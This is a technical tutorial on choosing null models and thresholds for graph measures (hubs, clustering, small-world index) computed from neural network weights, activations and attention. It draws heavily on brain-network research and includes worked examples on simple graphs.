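# Choosing null models for graph-based claims about neural network internals

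## What a graph claim says and why it needs a comparison

A trained neural network is a very large collection of numbers, and one way to make sense of it is to represent it as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes may be artificial neurons, words or larger parts of the network. Researchers have used tools from the study of social networks, power grids and brains to analyze these graphs, and have reported hubs, modules and short paths inside language models. Such reports get their meaning from comparison with a null model, a procedure that generates other graphs, or other neural networks, that keep some chosen properties of the original and are random in everything else.

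In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together while a language model reads text. They called the 50 best-connected neurons "hubs". In two small Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of those 50 remained hubs in every sample of text.

Every graph has 50 best-connected nodes, so identifying them is not a finding. It might be a finding that the same neurons stay in the top 50 across texts, but that depends on the comparison. If 50 neurons were drawn at random for each text, 40 repeats would be extremely unlikely. The number of repeats is harder to predict for a copy of the same model with random weights, run on the same texts. Some neurons might stay in the top 50 there too, because the random weights happen to give them a larger share of the signal common to all neurons. Of the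 two comparisons, only the one with the untrained copy helps show whether training created the hubs.

### The measures, on a graph of six nodes

Consider a graph with six numbered nodes. Node 1 is joined to each of the other five, node 2 to node 3, and node 4 to node 5, so node 6 has only its edge to node 1. Six nodes form 15 pairs and this graph has seven edges, so its density, the share of possible edges that are present, is 7/15, or 0.47. The definitions below mostly follow *Complex network measures of brain connectivity* (Rubinov and Sporns, 2010).

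A node's degree is its number of edges. Node 1 has degree 5, nodes 2 to 5 have degree 2, node 6 has degree 1, and the average is 2.3. A hub is a node whose degree, or another measure of centrality, is far above the average. There is no standard threshold, but node 1 is a hub under any reasonable one. It also has high betweenness, which is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. Eight of the ten pairs of other nodes are connected only through node 1.

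If the edges carry weights, a node's strength is the sum of the weights on its edges, and a node with many edges may not be much stronger than a node with few. Suppose each of node 1's five edges weighs 0.3, while the edges 2–3 and 4–5 weigh 0.9. Node 1 then has a strength of 1.5, and node 2 has a strength of 1.2 from only two edges, so the hub barely stands out. This matters for the Qwen result because every pair of neurons has a correlation. Until someone discards the weak correlations, every neuron has the same degree and only strength distinguishes them.

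Path length, L, is the smallest number of edges between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. Here seven pairs are one edge apart and the other eight are two apart, so L = 23/15, or 1.53.

The clustering coefficient, C, measures how often two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other. For a node i with degree k_i and e_i edges among its neighbours, C_i = 2e_i / (k_i(k_i − 1)). Node 2 has two neighbours, nodes 1 and 3, which share an edge, so C_2 = 1. Nodes 3, 4 and 5 also have a value of 1. Node 1 has five neighbours, which form ten pairs, two of which share an edge, so C_1 = 0.2. Node 6 has only one neighbour, so C_6 is 0 by convention. The average over the six nodes is C = 0.70.

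Another definition, transitivity, is the share of all two-edge chains in the graph that close into a triangle, rather than an average over nodes. For the same six dots, it is 6/14, or 0.43. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, note that the two versions often agree but can differ by a factor of ten. One freshwater food web in their collection counts as a small world under transitivity but not under the averaged version.

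Modularity, Q, scores a division of the nodes into groups as the share of edges that fall inside groups minus the share that a stated null model predicts. In the usual formula, with m edges in the graph, the expected number of edges between nodes i and j is k_i k_j / 2m, roughly what would result if every node kept its degree but connected to others at random. The best division of the example puts nodes 2 and 3 in one group and everything else in another. It places 71% of the edges inside groups, and the null predicts 59%, so Q is only 0.12. If the same seven edges instead formed two triangles joined by a single bridge, splitting the graph at the bridge would place 86% of the edges inside groups against an expected 50%, and Q would rise to 0.36. Modularity therefore includes a null model before any further testing starts. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) warns that a different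 null will generally produce different groups.

The small-world index includes a comparison in its definition. A small-world graph has tight local clusters and short paths between distant nodes. Humphries and Gurney measure this with the ratio (C/C_rand) / (L/L_rand), where C is the graph's clustering coefficient, L is its average shortest path length, and C_rand and L_rand are the values for comparable random graphs. A graph counts as small-world if the index exceeds 1 by more than chance would give. Computing the index therefore requires choosing which random graphs count as comparable.

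### The simplest null, and what it leaves out

Humphries and Gurney used the simplest choice, the uniform random graph (also called the Erdős–Rényi graph). It has the same number of nodes and edges as the original, and each edge is equally likely to join any pair of nodes. In practice researchers generate a few hundred or a thousand of these graphs by computer, but with six nodes and seven edges it is possible to count them all. There are 6,435 ways to place the edges, and 5,700 of them produce a connected graph. The random values below are for those 5,700, because L is not finite when two nodes have no path between them.

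| | Graph with a hub | Two triangles and a bridge | Uniform random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Highest degree | 5 | 3 | 5 in about one graph in 21 |
| Path length L | 1.53 | 1.80 | 1.66 on average |
| Clustering C | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.33 on average |
| Small-world index | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1 by definition |

Both drawings qualify as small worlds, with nearly the same score, though one is a star with two extra edges and the other is a pair of separate groups. *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain* describes a study by He and colleagues of 54 regions of the human cortex, based on scans of 124 people. Clustering there was 2.36 times the random value and path length 1.15 times, for an index of 2.04. The six-dot drawings score higher than that, so the index is a poor measure of how sophisticated a system is. It is also a poor basis for comparing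 graphs of different sizes, because the transitivity version grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes across the 27 real networks for which Humphries and Gurney could compute it. The index can mislead even at a fixed size. Rubinov and Sporns point out that very high clustering can push it above 1 even when the paths are long, and they recommend looking at clustering and path length separately.

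The uniform random graph ignores how edges are distributed among the nodes and what weights they have. In the graph with a hub, ignoring the degrees accounts for the entire result. Every graph with degrees 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 is the same graph with its nodes relabeled, so the small-world index is exactly 1 against a null that keeps each node's degree.

The same switch makes it impossible to test whether the hub is unusual. Against the uniform null, the hub would be just significant at the customary 5% level, since a node of degree 5 appears in 270 of the 5,700 random graphs, or 4.7%. But if the null keeps the degrees, every comparison graph contains the hub too.

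### A null model is a hypothesis

Váša and Mišić (2022), in *Null models in network neuroscience*, describe a spectrum of nulls, from liberal ones that preserve few properties of a network to conservative ones that preserve many. Each null can be read as the hypothesis that a feature of the network follows from the properties the null preserves. For clustering, the uniform random graph represents the hypothesis that it follows from the number of nodes and edges, and a null with fixed degrees represents the hypothesis that it follows from how many edges each node has.

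If the observed value falls well within the range of values from the null model, the null is enough to account for it, and no further explanation is needed. If the value falls well outside that range, the null does not account for it, but the reason is still unknown. For example, if a graph has far more clustering than the uniform null produces, the number of nodes and edges alone doesn't explain the clustering. The cause could be an interesting mechanism or just an uneven spread of degrees.

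How strict a null should be depends on the question. A null that preserved everything would return the original graph each time and could never be rejected, and *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024) cautions that overly strict nulls also limit how far a result generalizes. *Efficient coding in the economics of human brain connectomics* used a stricter and a looser null on the same brains. It used rewired graphs that keep the degrees for analyses that needed the degrees held fixed, and uniform random graphs to judge what the network's layout contributed overall.

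### The graphs that researchers make from a trained network

The properties a null model should preserve also depend on what the nodes and edges are, and the same neural network can yield several quite different graphs.

A weight graph is built from the learned parameters alone, without running any data through the network. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made each neuron a node and joined neurons in adjacent layers, using the absolute value of the learned connection as the edge weight. For convolutional image networks, the nodes were channels, groups of units that apply the same filter across the image. The team asked whether these graphs split into clusters, and compared them with untrained networks and with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The first comparison tests whether the architecture and its random starting weights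 are enough to explain the clustering, and the second tests whether each layer's mix of large and small weights is enough. For some of their networks, the two comparisons give different answers.

Building an activation-correlation graph requires running the model on data. Zheng and colleagues fed a model a passage of text, recorded the activation of every neuron in a layer at every token (a word or piece of a word), and computed the Pearson correlation for each pair of neurons. This gives a full table of numbers between −1 and 1, with about 0.6 million entries for a layer of 768 neurons. A threshold can then keep only the strongest few per cent. The nodes can also be larger components, such as attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) joined the heads whose activity was most similar across a set of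 questions. They report that models with a higher small-world index reason better. Their index differs from the one in the table above because it replaces path length with global efficiency, the average of one over the distance between nodes, and divides by values from random graphs that keep every node's degree. The two indices are therefore on different scales, despite sharing a name.

In an attention graph, the nodes are the tokens of one text, and the edge between two tokens carries the attention weight, which is roughly how much one token draws on the other. In most language models the edges point only backwards, since a token cannot attend to later tokens. *HalluZig* (2026) keeps only the top percentile of attention weights as edges. *CodeTD* (2026) objects to this kind of cutoff, arguing that nobody knows the right threshold and that a small change in it can abruptly change the graph's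 structure.

Attribution graphs are the most elaborate kind. In *Circuit Tracing*, a project of the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a substitute for part of the model that uses more interpretable units, called features. The nodes are the features active on one prompt, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the substitute gets wrong. The weight of an edge between two features is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its link to the target, which estimates the source's direct influence. Each prompt has its own graph, which can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers often use the pruned graph as evidence for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour.

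There are other kinds of graph besides these four. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a model's whole vocabulary as the nodes and builds the graph from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. This graph also has hubs, and in all six models studied, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the highest degree contain no letter or digit.

Rubinov and Sporns divide brain connections into anatomical (physical tracts), functional (correlations in activity) and effective (causal influences of one region on another). In these terms, a weight graph is anatomical, an activation-correlation graph is functional, and an attribution graph is meant to be effective. Attention graphs fit less neatly because attention weights are part of the model's computation but change with every text.

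Wiring and statistical dependence are easy to confuse when both are drawn as graphs. Two brain regions can be correlated with no tract between them, and two neurons in the same layer of a language model can be strongly correlated even though no weight joins them directly. The two may simply respond to the same input. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which builds correlation graphs for models that handle both images and text, states that such a graph is not a literal wiring diagram. The confusion matters most for path length, because a path in a weight graph is a route a signal could take, while a path in a correlation graph is a chain of statistical associations that information need not travel along.

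### Why brains are the place to learn from, and what safety work has to lose

Much of this work openly borrows its methods from neuroscience. Zheng and colleagues modelled their graphs on those that neuroscientists derive from brain scans, and Huang and colleagues say they adapted the standard procedure for functional brain networks. These methods bring the same problems with them, which neuroscientists have had much longer to encounter. In 2010, Rubinov and Sporns warned that the number of nodes, the number of edges and the spread of degrees greatly influence many graph measures, so researchers should test the measured values against null networks. The software that accompanied their article includes functions for generating these networks, listed on its *Network models* page.

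People who study artificial networks, unlike brain researchers, can also build an untrained copy of the system they are studying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes, as a general test, running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which an analysis that was not corrected for multiple comparisons found "activity" in a dead salmon.

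This matters in practice for AI safety because researchers have begun to build monitors that rely on graph structure. *HalluZig* and *CodeTD* both analyse attention graphs to catch hallucinations, plausible output that is wrong or unsupported. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, trained a hallucination detector on graphs that combine attention with the model's activations. Detectors are at least tested on labelled examples. If the structure a detector relied on were equally common in true and false answers, the test would show accuracy no better than chance. Attributing a good score to the graph requires a further test, such as rerunning the detector with the same information at each node but the edges scrambled.

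Audits are more exposed to this problem because there is often no known correct answer to check them against. Suppose an auditor finds a compact module in a model, labels it as the part that handles dangerous requests, and reports that it looks sound. If any network of that shape, trained or not, would yield an equally compact module, the audit has detected nothing. A similar problem has already occurred with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into features that people can label. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites work by Heap and colleagues, autoencoders trained on randomly initialized models get automated interpretability scores similar to those trained on real ones. An auditor who took a high score as proof that they understood a model could therefore reach the same conclusion about an untrained one.

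## How the choice of threshold creates or changes structure

An untrained copy of a network is a fair comparison only if the same procedure turns both networks into graphs. That procedure usually includes a threshold, a rule for which measured connections count as edges. Correlations and attention weights are continuous, and nearly every pair of nodes has one, but many graph measures were designed for graphs in which an edge is either present or absent.

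Brain researchers have not settled on a rule for thresholding. *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders* (Hallquist and Hillary, 2018) reviewed 106 studies that compared patients' brain networks with those of healthy people. Fifty-three studies kept the connections above a fixed value, 36 kept a fixed share of the strongest connections, seven did both and six kept every connection. The settings also vary. *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds* (Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues, 2015) lists cut-offs from earlier work that range from correlations of 0.1 to 0.8, and shares from 5% to 40%.

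### Five rules and their side effects

| Rule | What stays the same across graphs | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute cut-off: keep every connection above a set value | The strength an edge must have | Density, which rises and falls with overall connection strength |
| Fixed density, or proportional threshold: keep the strongest 10%, say | The number of edges, if the graphs have equally many nodes | The strength an edge must have, so weakly connected networks gain noisy edges |
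| Top k per node: keep each node's k strongest connections | The minimum degree | Weakly connected nodes, which get k edges anyway |
| Significance test: keep connections unlikely to arise if the true value were zero | The false-positive rate per pair | Density, which depends on the amount of data |
| No threshold: use all connections as weights | The set of edges | Any measure that depends on overall strength, or on the sum of many weak connections |

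The significance test suits language models badly, although it looks like the most principled of these methods. For a correlation computed from T independent samples, the usual 5% cut-off is about 2/√T, which is 0.2 for 100 samples and 0.02 for 10,000. A model can process 10,000 tokens quickly, so a correlation too small to matter can still become an edge. The test also admits noise unless researchers correct for the number of pairs. A layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs, so an uncorrected 5% test would produce about 14,700 edges even if no two neurons were related.

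Using a weighted graph avoids the arbitrary choice of a threshold. But according to *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010), differences in the weights affect the measures of a weighted graph much as differences in average degree affect those of an unweighted one.

Researchers also need a rule for negative values. If the activity of two neurons has a correlation of −0.8, they are strongly connected if the researcher takes absolute values and unconnected if the researcher discards negatives. In the review by Hallquist and Hillary, 23 studies discarded negative correlations, ten took absolute values, and 61 did not clearly report their method.

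### Hubs from a bell curve

Thresholding can also produce some of the features that researchers take as signs of organization. *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (Cantwell, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows this with very simple data. Each pair of nodes i and j gets a value X_ij from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The values of two pairs have correlation ρ if the pairs share a node and are independent otherwise. An edge joins i and j if X_ij is at least t.

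To generate such a graph with n nodes, for any ρ between 0 and 1/2:

1. Draw a standard normal number z_i for each node.
2. Draw another standard normal number y_ij for each pair.
3. Compute X_ij = √(1 − 2ρ) · y_ij + √ρ · (z_i + z_j).
4. Join i and j if X_ij ≥ t.

The number z_i represents node i's general tendency to have high values, and y_ij is noise specific to the pair. The variance of X_ij is (1 − 2ρ) + 2ρ = 1, as required. Two pairs that share node i also share z_i, so their covariance is ρ.

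The threshold follows from the average degree ⟨k⟩ that one wants. Each of a node's n − 1 possible edges exists with probability 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve below t, so

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − ⟨k⟩/(n − 1)).

For the variance of the degrees, count pairs of edges that meet at a node. A node of degree k has k(k − 1)/2 of them, so their expected number depends on the average of k², which is what the variance requires. The result is

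Var(k) = (n − 1) Φ(t) [1 − Φ(t)] + (n − 1)(n − 2) φ(t)² [ρ + ρ²t²/2 + ρ³(t² − 1)²/6 + …],

where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. Cantwell and colleagues write the series in brackets with Hermite polynomials, a standard family that begins 1, t, t² − 1. The first part of the formula is the variance for a uniform random graph, and everything after the plus sign comes from ρ.

In a graph with 1,001 nodes, an average degree of 10 and ρ = 0.1, each possible edge exists with probability 0.01, so t is about 2.33. The degree variance in a uniform random graph would be 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 9.9. The correlation between edges that share a node adds about 92.6, because two such edges both exist with probability 1.93 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. The total variance is about 102, so the standard deviation of the degrees rises from about 3 to about 10, as large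 as the average degree.

A correlation of 0.1 is modest, since 80% of the variance of each value is still pair-specific noise. But a node with average propensity (z = 0) has about 7 edges, one with z = 2 has about 37, and one with z = 3 has about 73. About 23 of the 1,001 nodes will have a z of 2 or more. A node with 37 edges would almost never occur in a uniform random graph with the same density, so a researcher who used that graph as the null would report about two dozen highly significant hubs.

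The graph would also appear to be a small world. The formulas of Cantwell and colleagues give an average of about 3.1 triangles per node, compared with 0.5 in the uniform random graph, and a 0.032 chance that two neighbours of a node are joined, compared with 0.010. Paths are also shorter, so the small-world index against the uniform null is above 3.

The long tail of highly connected nodes requires both a threshold and correlation between connection values that share a node. With a threshold but no correlation, the graph is a uniform random graph. With correlation but no threshold, node strength follows a bell curve. The hubs partly reflect real differences, because nodes with a high z do have higher values, but the threshold stretches a mild spread into an extreme one. Connection values that share a node often have something in common. In an attribution graph, for instance, the weights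 of all edges leaving a feature include that feature's activation.

In this model, the clustering coefficient shrinks towards zero as the graph grows with its average degree held fixed, even where the number of triangles per node increases. The model also has no communities. Cantwell and colleagues fitted it to real networks of friendships at a high school, co-authorship among scientists and interactions between proteins. It roughly reproduced all three degree distributions but generally gave less clustering than the data. High clustering or clear modules in a large graph therefore need some other explanation.

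Distance between nodes may be one source of the structure seen in a thresholded graph. *Effects of parcellation and threshold on brainconnectivity measures* describes a simulated brain in which the probability of a connection depends only on how far apart two regions are. After thresholding, the simulated network's clustering and path lengths were very close to those of measured brain networks.

Cantwell and colleagues also warn that their model does not apply directly to correlation matrices, whose entries constrain one another. If neurons A and B are strongly correlated, and B and C are too, then A and C must also be correlated. These constraints create clustering by themselves, and the model omits them, so it is not a suitable null for an activation-correlation graph.

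### What size and density do on their own

Even when a threshold creates no new structure, it sets the graph's density, and most graph measures depend on density and the number of nodes. In a uniform random graph, the expected clustering coefficient equals the density, so keeping twice as many edges doubles it. Van Wijk and colleagues had this problem with their recordings of 20 people who gripped an object in six ways. Clustering and path length differed between the conditions, but so did average degree, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to degree alone.

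Dividing a network measure by its value for a random graph can make it depend more on network size. For example, a ring in which every node is joined to its ten nearest neighbours has a clustering coefficient of 0.67 whether it has 100 nodes or 1,000. A uniform random graph with the same average degree has a clustering coefficient of about 0.10 with 100 nodes and 0.01 with 1,000. The ratio therefore rises from under 7 to about 67, although the pattern of connections is the same. In simulations by van Wijk and colleagues, random graphs that kept every node's degree gave nearly the same result as uniform random graphs. However, the simulated networks had fairly even degrees, and the two kinds of null could differ more for networks with strong hubs.

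The same authors computed the small-world index twice from one set of brain scans. The index was 7.84 with the cortex divided into 998 regions and 1.84 with the data averaged into 66 regions. They used simulated small-world networks of both sizes to estimate how much of that gap came from size alone. Size did not account for all of it, but the estimate depended on a simulation model that they had little reason to trust, and merging regions may itself have changed the structure. Comparisons between language models with different numbers of neurons or attention heads have the same difficulty.

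Holding density constant, rather than average degree, made clustering and path length much less sensitive to network size in these simulations, but the number of hubs still grew with the number of nodes.

### Why equal density can mislead

Fixed density became popular in patient studies because it removes differences in the number of edges. But when one group has weaker connections overall, reaching the same number of edges requires including lower correlations from that group, and a larger share of these are noise. Noisy edges fall more or less at random, so they shorten paths and break up clusters. As a result, the group with weaker connections appears to have a more random network.

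Van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks*, tested this on scans of 48 people with schizophrenia and 44 healthy controls. For each person they computed the correlations among 68 brain regions and kept the strongest 15%, or about 342 edges. The patients had higher global efficiency (p = 0.028) and somewhat lower clustering (p = 0.052). Their overall connectivity, meaning the average of their positive correlations, was also 4.8% lower, and across all 92 people overall connectivity correlated at −0.87 with efficiency. The differences in efficiency and clustering therefore may not show that schizophrenia makes brain networks more random.

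The team then removed the four patients with the lowest overall connectivity and the four controls with the highest.

| Sample | Patients and controls | Efficiency difference | Clustering difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48 and 44 | p = 0.028 | p = 0.052 |
| Matched on overall connectivity | 44 and 40 | p = 0.43 | p = 0.52 |
| Same size, people removed at random | 44 and 40 | p = 0.027 | p = 0.068 |

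The random removal shows that the smaller sample did not make the differences disappear. Matching might instead have done so by removing the most severely ill patients, so the researchers matched the groups again by removing seven controls and no patients. The differences still disappeared. They also changed the null model. An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles people between the groups, gave p = 0.015 for efficiency, but p rose to 0.46 when every shuffle had to preserve the 4.8% gap in overall connectivity.

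The disease might still both lower connectivity and rearrange the network, in which case matching would remove part of a real effect. Stronger evidence comes from 466 healthy people. Van den Heuvel and colleagues split each person's scan of about 15 minutes in half and compared the half with lower overall connectivity to the other. The lower-connectivity half had higher efficiency and lower clustering (p < 0.001 for both), the same pattern as in the patients. Disease can't explain this difference, and growing drowsiness is not a good explanation either, because the lower-connectivity half was about as likely to come first as second.

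The correction does not eliminate every finding. In a sample of people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a difference in clustering remained significant under both the matched permutation test (p = 0.022) and a statistical adjustment for overall connectivity (p = 0.035).

Fixed density can also distort results for single nodes. Hallquist and Hillary simulated 50 patients and 50 controls from one person's network of 264 brain regions. In the patients, they raised the correlations of three randomly chosen regions by 0.14 and lowered those of three others by 0.04, a change too small to detect in the weighted graphs. They repeated the simulation 100 times. With an absolute cut-off, the degree of the lowered regions did not differ significantly between groups (average t = −1.75). At fixed density, the difference was much larger (average t = −6.52). Both groups had the same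 total number of edges, so when the three strengthened regions gained edges, other regions had to lose them, and those with slightly weakened connections lost them first.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy is like comparing patients with controls. If correlations are weaker overall in the untrained copy, thresholding both graphs to the same density will give the untrained copy's graph noisier edges, and training will seem to have created clustering. Similarly, fine-tuning that strengthens a few neurons' connections could make other neurons appear to have lost connections.

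### Effects that changed sign

The choice of threshold can determine which of two networks appears to have more of some property, even when their correlations have ordinary distributions. Suppose the correlations in both networks follow a bell curve, averaging 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in network A, and 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in network B. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps 31% of the pairs in A and 50% of those in B. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps 6.7% in A and 2.3% in B. Network B is therefore denser than A at the lower cut-off but sparser at the higher one, and the ranking on any measure that follows density is likely to reverse too.

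Such reversals occur in real data. Garrison and colleagues scanned 50 men and 50 women, divided the brain into 278 regions and calculated graph measures at every absolute cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Average path length was significantly longer in women at some cut-offs and significantly longer in men at others. When they fixed density instead, it was longer in men at every density where the sexes differed. They found fixed density more stable in general, but path length could still be positively or negatively correlated with age, depending on the density.

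In *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022) thresholded graphs from 146 scalp EEG recordings to fixed densities and found a sex difference that reversed with the density chosen. Men had a significantly higher small-world index than women when the graphs kept most of their connections, but a significantly lower one when the graphs kept only the strongest. This was one case among 40 combinations of graph measure, synchrony measure and type of analysis, so it is better evidence that reversals can happen than that they are common.

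The small-world index seems especially sensitive to the choice of threshold. *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias* compared randomly assigned groups of people, between which there was no true difference, and measured how unstable the comparison was across thresholds. The small-world index was the least stable measure, and a simple count of the reconstructed nerve-fibre paths, which involves no graph analysis, was the most stable.

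### Choosing and reporting a threshold

A researcher should fix the thresholding rule and the range of cut-offs before seeing any results, because with a hundred possible cut-offs and several measures, some combination will probably look significant. The range also has to suit the size of the graph. *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* uses densities from 10% to 25%, with 15% as the main one, for a network of nine brain regions, and sets the lower limit partly to avoid disconnected nodes. Nine regions form only 36 pairs, so a density of 15% keeps about five edges, and connecting all nine nodes takes at least eight. In the same study's 200-region network, 15% is almost 3,000 edges.

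The next step is to compare overall connection strength before computing any graph measure. Van den Heuvel and colleagues recommend that every study test and report it. For a trained network and its untrained copy, this means comparing the whole distribution of correlations or weights, since two networks with the same average can still differ in their strongest few per cent. If the distributions differ, a researcher can look for a matched comparison, for example by generating many untrained copies and using those closest to the trained network in overall strength, although a good match may not exist.

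Statistical adjustment for density is a weaker substitute. When Hallquist and Hillary used an absolute cut-off and adjusted for each person's density, the false result for the three slightly weakened regions reappeared (average t = −6.59), because the adjustment forces the groups to have equal average degree. They advise adjusting only as a follow-up check on an effect already found without adjustment. For questions about single nodes, they prefer absolute cut-offs or weighted graphs to fixed density. Garrison and colleagues lean towards fixed density because it gave steadier results, but steadiness does not show that the results are correct.

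Running both rules is therefore sensible, as van Wijk and colleagues suggest, but their agreement is more informative for some measures than for others. If one network has weaker connections, an absolute cut-off leaves it with fewer edges, which tends to lengthen its paths, while fixed density gives it random shortcuts, which tend to shorten them. Because these biases are opposite, a difference in path length that appears under both rules is hard to attribute to connection strength. Both rules bias the weaker network's clustering downward, so agreement on clustering is much less reassuring.

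*Functional Organization of the Action Observation Network in Autism* (2015) illustrates the difference between absolute cut-offs and fixed densities. At 39 absolute cut-offs, the control group had shorter paths and higher local efficiency, a measure closely related to clustering. Its network was also denser at all 39, which could explain both results. At low fixed densities, the differences went in the same direction. This supports the path-length result, because the controls' stronger connections should have made their paths longer at a fixed density, but it adds little support for the local efficiency result.

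A study should then sweep the range, repeating the analysis at many thresholds, and report the whole curve along with the density and the number of disconnected nodes at each point. The curve can be misread without the number of disconnected nodes. Garrison and colleagues found that average path length first rose and then fell as the absolute cut-off increased, but they left disconnected nodes out of the calculation, which can make a graph that is falling apart seem to be getting more compact. In *Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks*, Brunner, Gajwani and colleagues (2025) reported their measures at all ten threshold levels but ran statistical tests only on the middle five, because the lowest levels removed hardly any edges and the highest disconnected many of the graphs. They also checked that significant effects kept the same direction from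 level to level.

Every null has to go through the same threshold rule as the original data. A null that randomizes the finished graph can't detect what the threshold did, because the threshold has already been applied. In the example with 1,001 nodes, a null that kept each node's degree would contain the same hubs, so the comparison would not show that the threshold had exaggerated them. Randomizing the original data and then repeating every step, including the threshold, avoids this. Adamovich and colleagues favour that approach for brain recordings. For neural networks, an untrained copy serves the same purpose if it goes through the full analysis.

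A sweep shows whether a result depends on the exact threshold, but it cannot remove a bias that is present at every threshold, as the biases described here usually are. For the thresholded bell curve with ρ = 0.1 and 1,001 nodes, the variance of the degrees is 10 times that of a uniform random graph at a density of 1%, 27 times at 5% and 38 times at 10%. Someone who swept that range would find excess hubs at every density and might call the finding robust. In the simulation by Hallquist and Hillary, the exaggerated loss of connections appeared at all densities from 5% to 25% and grew with density.

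The points on such a curve are not independent confirmations either. The graph at 10% density contains every edge of the graph at 5%, so the two must agree to some extent. Some methods avoid choosing one threshold by using the area under the curve. When van den Heuvel and colleagues tried this on healthy people who differed in overall connectivity, the false differences were more pronounced than at a single density, and smaller gaps in connectivity could produce them.

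## Why graphs built from correlations look clustered

Correlations constrain one another, so graphs built from them contain many triangles. These graphs can be far more clustered than a random graph of the same density, even when the underlying system has no clusters. A well-chosen threshold cannot fix this, because the problem is already present in the correlations.

### How two correlations limit a third

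Suppose neurons X and Y have correlation a, and Y and a third neuron, Z, have correlation b. The correlation between X and Z must then lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a short proof that bounds the correlation between two neurons, X and Z, using their correlations a and b with a third neuron, Y. The proof rescales each neuron's activity to mean 0 and variance 1. X then equals aY plus a remainder uncorrelated with Y, and Z equals bY plus a remainder of its own, also uncorrelated with Y. The parts that follow Y contribute ab to the correlation between X and Z. The remainders have standard deviations √(1 − a²) and √(1 − b²), so they can raise or lower that correlation by at most the product of those two numbers.

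For positive a and b, the lower limit is above zero when ab is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling a²b² reduces this condition to a² + b² > 1, so the third correlation must be positive whenever that holds. If a and b are equal, each has to exceed about 0.71.

Weaker correlations make a positive third correlation more likely but do not guarantee it. The same post proves that if two of the correlations are a and b, and the variables are otherwise random, the third averages ab.

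| X–Y and Y–Z | Lowest possible X–Z | Average X–Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.09 |

In a uniform random graph, two neighbours of a node are no more likely to share an edge than any other pair. In a correlation graph, two neighbours of a node Y both have high correlations with Y. If those correlations are a and b, the neighbours' correlation with each other is centred on ab instead of zero, so it passes the threshold for an edge more often and completes a triangle.

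### A random wiring that looks like a small world

Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, demonstrated the effect on a system whose wiring they knew. They joined each pair of 100 nodes with probability 0.1, which makes the wiring a uniform random graph. The activity of the nodes then followed a linear rule,

x(t) = A x(t − 1) + e(t),

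where x(t) lists the activity of every node at time t, A contains the wiring and each node's influence on itself, and e(t) is new random noise at each step. They ran this for 300 steps, correlated every pair of nodes, and chose the threshold that gave the correlation graph the same density as the wiring.

| | Wiring | Correlation graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering C | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| Path length L | 2.16 | 2.31 |
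| Small-world index | 1 (the reference) | 2.04 |

The index of 2.04 happens to equal the value reported for the 54 regions of human cortex, yet here the wiring was random.

The extra triangles come largely from shared neighbours. With unlimited data, the covariances between the nodes are the entries of I + A² + A⁴ + …, where I is the identity matrix. The entry of A² for two nodes grows with the number of neighbours they share and with any direct edge between them. Three nodes that are all connected to a fourth are therefore correlated with one another, and they can form a triangle in the correlation graph even though no two of them share an edge in the original graph.

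Correlations estimated from a run of only 300 steps can contain sampling error, so Hlinka and colleagues calculated the exact correlations for their main study. They used networks of 50, 200 and 500 nodes, five coupling strengths, and 24 densities each for the wiring and the correlation graph, from 1 down to below 0.01. For each setting they drew 20 random wirings. In the great majority of settings, the small-world index was above 1 for all 20, and it sometimes reached the hundreds. The exceptions were cases where the wiring and the correlation graph had the same, very low density. In those cases, the threshold kept mainly the correlations between directly connected nodes, which are the strongest in this model. But a researcher usually doesn't know the density of the wiring and so can't match it. Also, when the team gave the connections unequal strengths, some indirectly connected nodes became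 more strongly correlated than some directly connected ones, and the bias at equal densities grew.

Almost all of the effect came from clustering, since path lengths stayed close to the random baseline. The highest indices may be partly due to sparse graphs that had broken into pieces, which makes path length harder to measure. Among graphs that stayed connected, the index still reached about 10.

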